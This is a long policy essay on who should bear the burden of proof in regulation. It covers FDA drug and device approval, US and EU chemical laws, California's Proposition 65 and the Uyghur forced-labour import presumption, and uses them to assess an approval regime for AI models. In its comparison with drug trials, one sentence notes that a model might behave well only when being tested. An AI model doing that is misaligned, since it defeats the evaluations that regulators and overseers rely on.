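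This answers the charge of paralysis, but someone still has to estimate *D* when deciding which threats are serious enough and how much risk is acceptable. Sachs doubts that legislators can quantify every trade-off and warns that demanding a complete analysis lets companies delay regulation indefinitely. His disagreement with Sunstein is therefore partly about what should happen before the analysis is complete, and Sachs would make the company bear the consequences of that delay.

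He would reverse the burden only in some cases. Chainsaws and skydiving are dangerous, but users know the risk and can sue if something goes wrong, so a review before sale would waste money and experts' time. Approval in advance makes more sense when the victims never agreed to the risk and the company could not pay for the damage. These criteria favor advance approval for an AI system that might help someone cause an epidemic, but not for one that sometimes recommends a bad restaurant.

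### When experts disagree about *p*

The formula is hardest to use when nobody agrees how likely the harm is. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists don't agree on the probability and say only that most consider it greater than zero. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

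A probability above zero does not by itself justify refusal, because the threshold is also above zero unless refusal has no downside. The argument depends instead on the size of *H*. If extinction would be a million times worse than losing a useful system, the threshold is about one in a million. Assuming the worst case would then decide the outcome, as it does in courts that make that assumption, so a regulator first needs some evidence for *p*.

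Suppose *H* is 99 and *D* is 1, and two experts put the chance that a model is unsafe at 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent, on either side of the 1 per cent threshold. A regulator unsure whom to believe can average the estimates, because the expected loss rises in proportion to *p*. With equal weights the average is about 5 per cent, so the regulator should refuse. Even if the more worried expert gets only a tenth of the weight, the average is 1.09 per cent and the regulator should still refuse. The more pessimistic expert will usually prevail when *H* is much larger than *D*. That is reasonable if the expert has good evidence, but it also gives anyone who wants to block a product a reason to exaggerate. The regulator should therefore ask both experts to explain the basis for their figures, and should give little weight to any figure without one.

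Some writers would do without probabilities. An article on Lawfare, a law and security website, recommends the "maximin" rule for AI, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst result of approval is a loss of 99 and the worst result of refusal is a loss of 1, so maximin favours refusal however small *p* is. But it favours approval if someone imagines a still worse disaster that the model could have prevented. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which discusses cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, treats maximin as tempting but problematic. According to Sachs, even Sunstein accepts a limited principle against catastrophes, but only where preventing them would not be hugely expensive.

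It is better to look for evidence that would change both experts' minds. Suppose safe models pass a test 90 per cent of the time and dangerous models pass it 20 per cent of the time. If the model passes once, the worried expert's estimate of the risk falls from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent, which is still too high for release. After a second, independent pass it falls to about 0.5 per cent, and both experts should favour release, though they still disagree about the risk. Two failures would raise the optimist's estimate from 0.1 per cent to 6 per cent, and both should favour refusal. Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to pay for these tests.

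This works only if the experts agree on how often safe and unsafe systems pass the test. For the risk of extinction, they would probably dispute those rates too, because nobody has a sample of systems known to have caused it. More testing might then leave them disagreeing as much as before, and the legal burden would decide the outcome. A legislature that puts the burden on the developer in these circumstances should make any refusal temporary and set a date for reviewing the evidence, since a delay does less harm than a permanent ban if the worried expert is wrong.

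## What happened when makers of drugs and medical devices had to prove their case

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to provide evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to provide evidence that it works. Makers of the riskiest medical devices have faced similar rules since 1976. Economists have estimated how many bad products this burden of proof keeps out, and how many good ones it delays or prevents, by comparing products before and after the rules changed and between countries with different rules. Their findings are relevant to AI because several proposals for licensing AI models copy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

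### From a poisonous syrup to proof of effectiveness

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic ingredient of antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that argues for premarket approval of AI models. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe.

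Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, and the FDA could extend that deadline only to 180 days. The FDA could refuse a drug because the company had not adequately shown it to be safe, so the company bore the legal burden of proof if the agency reached a decision. If the FDA missed the deadline, the company could sell the drug without having met that burden.

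Congress removed the deadline in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. From then on, no company could sell a new drug until the FDA had found it safe and effective for its intended use. Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials to the agency, which could change or stop them.

Thalidomide is an awkward argument for these amendments, because the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law. The drug never went on sale in the United States, but its maker gave it to doctors for experimental use, and *Certified Safe* mentions 17 American cases. According to an article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, the agency was still reviewing thalidomide when the news broke and might have approved it. The article quotes two drug researchers who thought that even the 1962 rules would have let it through. The new controls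 on trials did address the experimental use. The effectiveness requirement came from a different concern, raised in Senate hearings since 1959, that companies were charging high prices for new drugs of doubtful value.

The effectiveness requirement also applied to drugs that companies had introduced since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess them. By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products, and the agency had found 1,051 of them, about 31 per cent, ineffective.

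### Fewer new drugs

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 amendments. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a chemical formula nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the amendments using a statistical model based on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The model matched the data for 1948 to 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. But the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The model treats that drop as part of a cycle and predicts a recovery, which did not happen.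 A prediction based on only 15 years of data is a weak basis for ruling out every other cause.

Companies might have used up the easier discoveries, for example, or thalidomide might have made them more cautious whatever the law required. Britain is a partial check because its companies worked with the same science and British families had suffered far more from thalidomide. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so its output fell by more than half relative to Britain's. That is a large effect, though smaller than Peltzman's model implies. He thought the comparison understated the damage, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and might have abandoned drugs that were too expensive to test for the FDA.

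Defenders of the amendments argued that having fewer drugs was no loss because the missing ones did not work. Peltzman tested this with sales data, assuming that doctors would discover within four years that a drug was ineffective and stop prescribing it. If the old law had let in many useless drugs, drugs introduced before 1962 should have lost customers faster than later ones, but they hardly did. New chemical entities from 1960–62 had on average 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their markets one year after launch, and the same share after four years. Peltzman put the money wasted on ineffective new chemical entities at only $0.4 million in their first year. He estimated that the amendments cost consumers $330 million to $400 million a year overall, comparable to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescription drugs.

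That result depends on doctors being able to recognise a useless drug. Many patients get better without treatment, so a doctor can easily credit a drug that did nothing. The review of older products found nearly a third of them ineffective even though many had been selling for years, which suggests that steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works. Peltzman's dollar figures cover only new chemical entities, while the review also covered combinations and copies of existing drugs, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Peltzman left safety out of these calculations, and preventing one disaster like thalidomide could outweigh years of the losses he estimated.

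Some of the missing drugs were useful. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, new medicines for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain from 1963 to 1973 while the FDA approved none. Delay does more harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic paper, estimates that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It also finds that consumers gained overall when the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017, because lower prices outweighed some loss of innovation.

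### A different standard for each disease

A regulator can change how much proof it requires while leaving the burden on the company. Drug trials usually use a statistical threshold of 2.5 per cent, which gives a drug with no effect a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used American data on the burden of 25 deadly diseases to calculate which threshold would do patients the least harm for each disease. They weighed the side effects of an ineffective drug against the suffering and death that an effective one would prevent.

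For pancreatic cancer, which had no good treatment, the best threshold was 23.9 to 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual one. A dying patient loses little by trying a drug that fails, but may lose years of life if the regulator rejects one that works. For prostate cancer, which usually kills more slowly, the best threshold was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the usual rule was slightly too lenient. An earlier version of the paper (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gave thresholds of 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

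These figures are based on the same reasoning as the threshold formula for wrongful approval and wrongful refusal, so they depend on assumptions about how likely a new drug is to work and how much it would help. But the gap between the figures for pancreatic and prostate cancer is so wide that modest changes in those assumptions would probably not close it. A single standard for every product is therefore likely to be too strict for some and too lax for others.

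The FDA has recently moved towards Bayesian statistics, which suit this approach. A conventional analysis calculates how surprising a trial's results would be if the drug did nothing. A Bayesian analysis combines the results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that the drug works, which a regulator needs to compare the two errors. The agency accepted Bayesian methods for devices in 2010 but did not issue similar guidance for drugs until 2026, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The draft guidance for drugs covers using these methods to provide the main evidence that a drug is safe and effective.

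The FDA's guidance on Bayesian trials may not much reduce the amount of proof required. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, expresses disappointment that the first design approach in the guidance is to calibrate a trial to its rate of false positives. A company that follows this approach would still have to limit the chance that a useless drug passes. The guidance is also not legally binding.

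### Devices that resemble older devices

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, generally only have to register their factories. Class III devices, such as coronary stents, generally need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. Makers of Class II devices, which fall in between, usually follow a route called 510(k), named after a section of the 1938 act. They must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

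Under 510(k), the maker still bears a burden of proof, but it must prove that its device is similar to an older one rather than that it is safe. Proving similarity is much cheaper. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly young companies that put the average cost of reaching the market at $24 million for 510(k) and $75 million for premarket approval. Similarity is good evidence of safety if the older device was safe and the differences do not affect safety. But the older device may itself have reached the market because it resembled a still older one, and small differences can add up until the newest device has little in common with anything tested on patients.

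The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant, through 510(k) without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. In 2011 Diana Zuckerman and two colleagues counted the FDA's most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 80 of the 113 involved devices cleared through 510(k), while 21 involved devices with premarket approval. Devices capable of killing people had therefore often reached the market through the less demanding process. The counts do not establish that 510(k) devices are more dangerous, because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year that way and grants premarket approval to only a few dozen new ones. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded in 2011 that 510(k) was not enough to assure safety.

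The heavier route mainly burdens the first company to market a new kind of device. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found that a novel device spends about 34 per cent longer in approval than the first device to follow it, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. She estimated that this costs the pioneer 7 per cent of the revenue it could expect over the product's life. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers.

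### Stents in Europe and America

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used monthly hospital data from 2004 to 2013 to compare the United States and the European Union on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. American makers had to show that a stent was safe and effective, while makers in the European Union had to show only that it was safe.

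| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Share of stents with a published clinical trial | 20 per cent of those sold only in the EU | 85 per cent |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 280 for stents sold only in the EU | 1,313 |

European doctors also got the products sold in both markets ten months earlier than American doctors, but had much less information when choosing between products. Of the stent models sold in Europe, 81 per cent never reached America, though these made up only 23 per cent of the stents that European doctors implanted.

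Grennan and Town also found that when a stent was going through American trials, its use in Europe became steadier and rose on average, which suggests that doctors were learning from the results. Other stents showed neither pattern. Doctors learned practically nothing about a stent's quality from using it, partly because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and what happened next. This is a further reason to doubt Peltzman's assumption that four years of sales show whether a drug works.

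Grennan and Town used these patterns to estimate how much testing would have been best for patients and manufacturers combined. American requirements were not statistically different from that level. Europe could have increased the combined benefit by 3 to 7 per cent by requiring more testing, even after accounting for delays and products that would never have appeared. Europe also benefited from the American rules, and would have lost 6.4 per cent if the United States had required as little testing as Europe did.

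The study does not show whether safety testing is worth its cost, because both markets required it. It also covers only one product, whose benefits doctors can measure and whose makers had the money to run large trials. Its estimates also depend on how much regulators can learn after approval. At the extreme, if tracking patients after approval provided as much information as a trial at no extra cost, the gain would be 15 to 18 per cent. A regulator that can collect good evidence once a product is in use therefore has less reason to require all of it in advance.

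### When the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved types of device into a less strictly regulated class. Twelve types went from Class III to Class II, so their makers no longer needed full approval, and 56 went from Class II to Class I, so their makers no longer had to show similarity to an existing device. He compared each type with similar devices that stayed in their original class.

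In the first group, patents and new device submissions rose by at least 140 per cent. The number of companies submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose by 600 per cent, but from a low base of one per device type every ten years. The companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions most. Prices of the related medical procedures did not change much for this group, but they fell by 32 per cent for devices that moved to Class I. That estimate was less than half as large when human coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures.

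Moving devices from Class III to Class II made no statistically clear difference to serious injuries, though hospitalisations may have risen. After the move to Class I, hospitalisations were 61 to 71 per cent lower than Rogers would have expected. He thinks lawsuits explain this. Companies that complied with FDA rules had a partial defence when injured patients sued, and they lost it when the rules were removed. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones that could go bankrupt instead of paying damages. In a later round of deregulation, companies had no such defence to lose, and safety did not improve.

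Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier draft, raised the simpler possibility that changes in who reported injuries could look like changes in safety. The FDA's injury database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, around the time many devices moved to Class I. Rogers's current version checks the result in several ways, such as dividing injuries by the number of procedures for the 15 device types where he could, and the decline remains. A reporting error is therefore less likely, but still possible.

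Both agree that the results do not apply to every device. The FDA reclassified types that it already considered relatively safe, and Fiedler doubts that moving the rest of Class III to a lower class would have the same effects. Rogers also finds that safety was more likely to worsen for newer types of device. His estimates suggest that a type should be about 30 years old before it leaves Class III and about 63 before it leaves Class II. Those ages are rough, but the pattern makes sense because once makers and doctors know how a product fails, they have less to learn from a premarket test.

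This supports a burden of proof that starts heavy and becomes lighter with experience. It also counts against giving a developer immunity from lawsuits in return for obtaining approval, at least once the product is familiar and the developer can pay for the harm.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator decides which tests a company must run, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell its product. Each power strengthens the other, because a company that cannot sell without passing the tests has to take them seriously.

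A drug company will also need the agency's approval for its next product, so it has a reason to keep a good reputation there. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies lack such motives, since the largest can treat fines as a cost of doing business. An approval requirement should give frontier developers a similar motive, because they release one model after another and a delay to the next could cost them more than a fine.

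Training a frontier model, like developing a drug, is so expensive that few companies can do it. It also requires large data centres that a regulator could monitor. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this could change if training became cheaper or if small organisations learned to improve existing models substantially.

An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is, because it can change after approval. A drug's molecule stays the same, so evidence from thousands of patients all concerns one product. But a developer can retrain a model, and a deployer can connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. A regulator that required fresh approval after every change would be overwhelmed, but one that ignored changes could end up with approvals for models that no longer exist. Letting a developer show that a new version resembles an approved one would work like 510(k) clearance for medical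 devices, with the same risk that small differences accumulate.

An unapproved drug is fairly harmless on a laboratory shelf, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it at once. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether the approval process should begin before training rather than before sale.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. It asks whether the drug does what the maker claims for patients with a particular disease, and it can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses. The same model may help one person revise an essay and another plan a crime, so the regulator has no single benefit to weigh against the risks. Drug approval is a much better comparison for a system built to do one job, such as finding tumours in X-rays.

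Controlled trials are possible for some AI risks. The hypothetical weapons-planning experiment with forty volunteers had the same basic design as a drug trial. But people who test drugs usually know what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate how often a given dose causes it. People who test AI models can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Training might also lead a model to behave well only when it is being tested, whereas a molecule behaves the same way in a trial as it does after it goes on sale.

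The hardest feature of drug regulation to reproduce for AI is a measurable outcome. Even drug trials often measure a substitute for what matters, such as whether a tumour shrinks rather than whether the patient lives longer, but researchers can later check the substitute against deaths. A volunteer's score on an attack-planning exercise is also a substitute, but there have been too few attacks to show how well the score predicts them. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for frontier AI.

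Without such indicators, a developer may not know what it has to prove. A July 2026 article from the Cato Institute criticized the White House's evaluations of frontier models, which it called an "FDA for AI" in practice, because nobody knew what had made certain models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement as the other main obstacle, since it is difficult even for drugs. They cite a study of the follow-up research that companies promised when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. If an AI regulator approved a downloadable model on condition of further testing, it could not withdraw the model if the developer never ran the tests. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules.

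Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could only inspect products and remove them from the market. The present system developed over decades as scientists learned how to run trials. European regulators once required less evidence than the FDA, but they moved towards its standards and did not cause it to lower them. Reporting duties and lighter rules for AI could similarly produce the tests that an approval system would need. However, drug regulators learned partly from disasters such as the sulfanilamide poisonings, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from.

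## What happened with chemicals, warnings and imported goods

A drug company must satisfy the regulator before it sells a drug, but legislatures have placed the burden of proof differently for other products. For decades, American law required the regulator to prove that an industrial chemical was dangerous, while the European Union decided in 2006 to demand safety data from companies. California makes businesses warn people about certain chemicals unless they can prove that exposure is low. US customs law presumes that any goods from Xinjiang, in China, were made with forced labour. None of these laws was a controlled experiment, but together they give a good idea of how companies respond when proof is expensive, when their products are already on sale, or when nobody can get the evidence.

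### An American law that left proof to the regulator

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies sell most chemicals without testing them, and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prove any danger. Companies did not have to supply routine safety information about chemicals already on sale before 1979. Sachs (2009), in *Jumping the Pond*, reports that these older chemicals made up about 64,000 of the 82,000 chemicals introduced in the United States, and about 99 per cent of the market by volume.

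To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing the harm against the cost of the restriction. It also had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection. By 2009 it had restricted five chemicals under this power.

The EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous, or that it was made in large quantities and people or the environment were exposed to it. In practice, the agency often had to assess a risk before it could demand the data needed to assess it. A testing rule took between two and ten years, and the agency issued them for fewer than 200 of the older chemicals. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before production and hand over any toxicity data it had, but it did not have to generate new data. Only 15 per cent of these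 notices contained health or safety information.

The EPA's largest attempt to use its powers concerned asbestos. After ten years of hearings and a record of 100,000 pages, it banned most uses in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), finding fault with the agency's cost estimates and the breadth of the ban. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, and the judges wanted it to consider the milder options in between. This requirement resembles the necessity stage of a proportionality test, but under the statute it applied to every restriction, whether or not constitutional rights were at stake. As of 2009, the EPA had not tried to restrict another chemical under that power.

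Cranor, in *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65*, cites a 1984 survey by the National Research Council that allows a rough comparison between products under different rules:

| Type of product | Share with no toxicity data |
|---|---|
| Chemicals made in amounts above a million pounds a year | 78 per cent |
| Chemicals made in smaller amounts | 76 per cent |
| Cosmetics | 56 per cent |
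| Food additives | 46 per cent |
| Pesticides | 36 per cent |
| Drugs | 25 per cent |

New drugs, pesticides and new food additives needed approval before sale, while the other products generally did not. We would expect this ranking if putting the burden of proof on makers produces evidence. But scientists have other reasons to study substances that people swallow or that farmers use as poisons, so the burden may explain only part of the difference.

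The 1976 act also put the burden of proof on the regulator and set a very demanding test, so it is hard to say which did more to prevent regulation. Congress partly separated the two in 2016, when it amended the act to remove the "least burdensome" requirement, tell the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, and let the agency order tests more easily. The EPA still had to prove that older chemicals were dangerous, but in 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported, and restricted several industrial solvents. A regulator that bears the burden can therefore act if the legislature doesn't require it to prove too much.

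Congress did shift the burden of proof for new chemicals. A company may not start producing one until the EPA has made a finding about its risk, and if the EPA has too little information to judge, it must limit or prohibit the chemical.

### Data before sale in Europe

The European Union's chemicals law, known as REACH, requires any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year to register it and supply data on its hazards. Companies that make or import larger amounts must supply more data. Older chemicals also had to be registered, by deadlines between 2010 and 2018. By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances in nearly 90,000 files, according to the European Chemicals Agency. Registration cost more than €2 billion, according to the European Commission's 2018 review.

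Registration is less demanding than drug approval. A company has to file the required data, but nobody has to find the chemical safe before it goes on sale. If the data suggest danger, regulators must usually justify restricting it. The company's duty is therefore close to an evidential burden.

REACH places a legal burden of proof on companies that want to use some of the most hazardous substances, including some that cause cancer. After a cut-off date, a company may use a listed substance only with an authorisation. To get one, it must show that it controls the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Sweden challenged an authorisation for lead chromate paint pigments, and in 2019 the EU's General Court held that an application must fail if doubt remains about whether an alternative exists.

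The burden has less effect than this ruling suggests, because a company that applies in time can keep using the substance until the Commission decides. A group of companies applied in 2015 to use chromium trioxide, a carcinogen, in metal plating and other processes. The cut-off date passed in 2017, the Commission granted the authorisation in 2020, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of it in 2023 because of gaps in the evidence on exposure and alternatives. By then, companies had used the substance for more than five years after the cut-off without a valid finding in their favour. A company loses sales when its American drug application stalls, whereas an applicant under this part of REACH benefits from delay even though it bears the legal burden.

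REACH offers fairly good evidence that a burden on companies produces data, since many of them would not have compiled these files voluntarily. Its effect on health is much harder to isolate. It also introduced new restrictions and made suppliers tell customers about hazards, and it applied across the European Union, so researchers have no member state without the law to use as a comparison. Sachs called REACH a superior model, but he wrote before the first of these deadlines, so his argument rests on the law's design rather than its results.

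### Warn people or prove that the risk is small

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. Under the law, the state lists chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Starting a year after a chemical is listed, businesses with at least ten employees must warn anyone they knowingly expose to it. By 2006 the list contained about 502 carcinogens and 277 reproductive toxicants, according to Cranor.

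A business need not warn if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that the exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, a lifetime of exposure must cause no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people. For a reproductive toxicant, exposure must be below a thousandth of the level at which scientists have observed no effect. Doubt about the level of exposure counts against the business. Businesses therefore have a reason to want clear official limits, which they often resist under other laws. In 1991, a state scientific committee recommended publishing limits for individual carcinogens, and a business that stays below the published limit is safe from suit.

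Penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and each sale can count as a separate violation. Private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, count more than 5,000 lawsuits and 22,000 notices threatening to sue.

Many manufacturers changed their products instead of warning customers. Cranor reports that companies removed mercury from nasal spray and reduced lead in calcium supplements, dishes and power cords. Polsky (2017) told California legislators in written testimony, *Proposition 65*, that thousands of products had been reformulated. Her article with Schwarzman uses interviews with companies to describe less visible effects. For example, retailers used the state's list to get ingredient information from reluctant suppliers, and other legislatures borrowed the list for their own laws.

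These accounts come from people close to the law. Polsky used to enforce it for the state, and Cranor sat on the committee that recommended the published limits. Polsky and Schwarzman describe their article as intentionally lopsided because they did not set out to assess the law's faults. Cranor acknowledged that someone would still have to compare California's reductions with those in other states.

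In a 2024 study, Knox and colleagues at the Silent Spring Institute, which studies chemicals and breast cancer, attempted something like this with blood and urine samples from a national health survey. Levels of several chemicals fell after California listed them, but they fell in other states too. Manufacturers may have reformulated products for the whole country because California is such a large market. Federal rules, consumer pressure or changing habits could also be responsible, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart by comparing states. As levels of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics and can linings, went down, levels of its close relative bisphenol S, which California had not yet listed, went up. A burden that applies only to listed chemicals can push companies towards substitutes that nobody has assessed.

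Critics complain most about pointless warnings and lawsuits. A proposed cancer warning for coffee attracted so much ridicule that California exempted coffee in 2019. A federal court blocked warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate in 2020, ruling that they forced companies to take a side in a scientific controversy. Lawyers can also profit from settlements that do little for public health. California's Attorney General tries to prevent this by reviewing settlements, and plaintiffs must provide expert evidence before they sue. But Polsky concedes that plaintiffs concentrate on the few chemicals that are easiest to test for, so some industries face too many suits while others escape them.

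### Presuming that goods involve forced labour

American law has banned imports made with forced labour for almost a century, but officials had to build a case against particular goods or producers. That was difficult in Xinjiang, a region of western China where the state runs labour programmes for Uyghurs and other minorities and independent inspectors cannot work freely. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in effect since June 2022, therefore reversed the burden by presuming that certain goods were made with forced labour. The Department of Homeland Security's report to Congress, *2025 Updates to the Strategy to Prevent the Importation of Goods* (2025), explains that the presumption covers any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list. An importer can rebut it only with "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labour was involved, a higher standard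 than "more likely than not".

By August 2025, customs officers had stopped 16,755 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a think-tank report that strongly supports the law. Officers had released 38 per cent of the shipments stopped in the 2022 fiscal year and 49 per cent of those stopped in 2023, according to NOTUS's news report *Congress Tried to Address Forced Labor*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) put the share at only about 6.5 per cent for the 2025 fiscal year.

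Officers may have become stricter, but they were also stopping different goods. NOTUS's *The Government Quietly Changed How It’s Enacting a Forced Labor Import Ban* reports that officers' attention moved from solar panels to car parts, and that the value of goods stopped fell from nearly $280 million in February 2024 to $9.2 million in February 2025. An importer has much less reason to pay for supply-chain documents to free a cheap box of car parts than to free a container of solar panels. A low release rate can therefore reflect the cost of proof as well as the share of goods made with forced labour.

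The totals are also hard to compare across years because CBP, the US customs agency, now counts each import transaction as a separate shipment. On that basis, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports 17,651 detentions and 10,959 refusals from October 2024 to April 2026.

The government still has to enforce a reversed burden, since customs officers must suspect a link to Xinjiang before they stop a shipment. In a letter also signed by several colleagues, members of Congress DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) wrote that customs had stopped an average of 1,062 shipments a month from November 2024 to March 2025, but only 224 a month over the next five months. They suspected that new tariffs had diverted the agency's staff.

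Even when there is reason for suspicion, it can be hard to link imported goods to Xinjiang. Reuters' *How firms linked to sanctioned Chinese cotton giant sell clothes* (2026) traced at least $5 million of cotton goods sold to America by three Vietnamese manufacturers with close ties to a listed Chinese company. The reporters could not determine whether the clothes contained Xinjiang cotton, partly because manufacturers commonly blend cotton from several sources.

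The official list avoids this difficulty by making a company's identity the trigger. It grew from 20 names in 2022 to 190 in October 2026, when the government added three Chinese genetics companies. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026), officials had found that the companies helped the Xinjiang authorities run mass surveillance. Helping with surveillance is, by itself, weak evidence that forced labour was used to make a gene-sequencing machine. This kind of trigger can become a sanction for other misconduct if officials list companies for reasons that have little to do with the presumed fact.

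Companies changed their suppliers. CSIS reports that imports of vinyl flooring fell by 48 per cent in a year after officers began stopping shipments. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make solar-grade silicon fell from about 41 per cent in 2021 to 24.8 per cent by 2025. The most useful comparison comes from BBC tests of tomato paste sold as Italian, which found Chinese tomatoes in some British and European products but in none of the American ones. This suggests that American import rules made a difference.

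It is less clear how much of that difference this presumption caused. The United States had already restricted tomatoes, cotton and solar products under its older law. Testimony to the CECC, a congressional commission on China, describes a ban on all Xinjiang cotton from January 2021. The main American solar trade association had told its members in 2020 to move their supply chains, and subsidies later encouraged production elsewhere. The effect on workers is even less certain. Chinese government reports suggest more than three million labour transfers in 2023, up from the year before, and researchers cannot safely interview the people affected.

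### Exempting products already on sale

Congress exempted older chemicals in 1976 because the chemical industry lobbied for it, not because those chemicals were safer. The exemption perversely favoured them, since a manufacturer could keep selling an untested chemical from the 1950s but had to notify the EPA and risk a delay to replace it with a safer new one. Sachs notes that legislatures often justify such exemptions for factories by arguing that old plants will soon close. That reasoning fails for chemicals because a chemical formula does not wear out.

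Years of use can sometimes replace a test, as they did for the medical devices that the FDA moved into less regulated classes. But this works only if someone records any harm the product causes. A cancer that appears twenty years after exposure to a common solvent looks like any other cancer, so a solvent can sell for decades without anyone learning whether it is safe.

REACH is evidence that a law can cover products already on sale if it gives companies time to comply. Its deadlines were spread over eight years, starting with the chemicals sold in the largest amounts or of greatest concern. An AI law could similarly require developers to test models already in use, starting with the most capable. If the law covered only new models, a developer could avoid the burden by keeping an older, less carefully tested model on sale. For models that people have already downloaded, the law could apply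 to companies that offer them as a service.

### Filing enough to satisfy the form

The European Chemicals Agency checks every registration for missing entries, but until 2020 it had to examine the content of only 5 per cent of files. The minimum is now 20 per cent. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened files for the chemicals sold in the largest amounts and reported in 2018 that roughly a third did not meet the legal requirements. Companies often replaced a required test with an argument that a similar chemical was safe. REACH allows such arguments, which spare laboratory animals, if the company justifies the comparison. Many of the justifications were poor. A company could usually keep selling the chemical while the agency asked for more information.

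Importers have filed weak evidence too. Robert Kossick, a trade lawyer, told NOTUS that supply-chain maps are "one of the easiest things in the world to manipulate". He said some foreign suppliers had offered to write whatever his clients needed. He doubted that anything he had submitted amounted to clear and convincing proof, but customs often accepted such documents.

In California, the form of the warnings caused much of the problem. A 1988 regulation let businesses avoid liability with a standard warning that did not have to name the chemical or explain how to avoid it. According to Polsky, businesses had asked for this because they did not want to write a separate warning for each source of exposure. As a result, parking garages had signs that were useless to drivers. The state adopted more specific rules in 2016.

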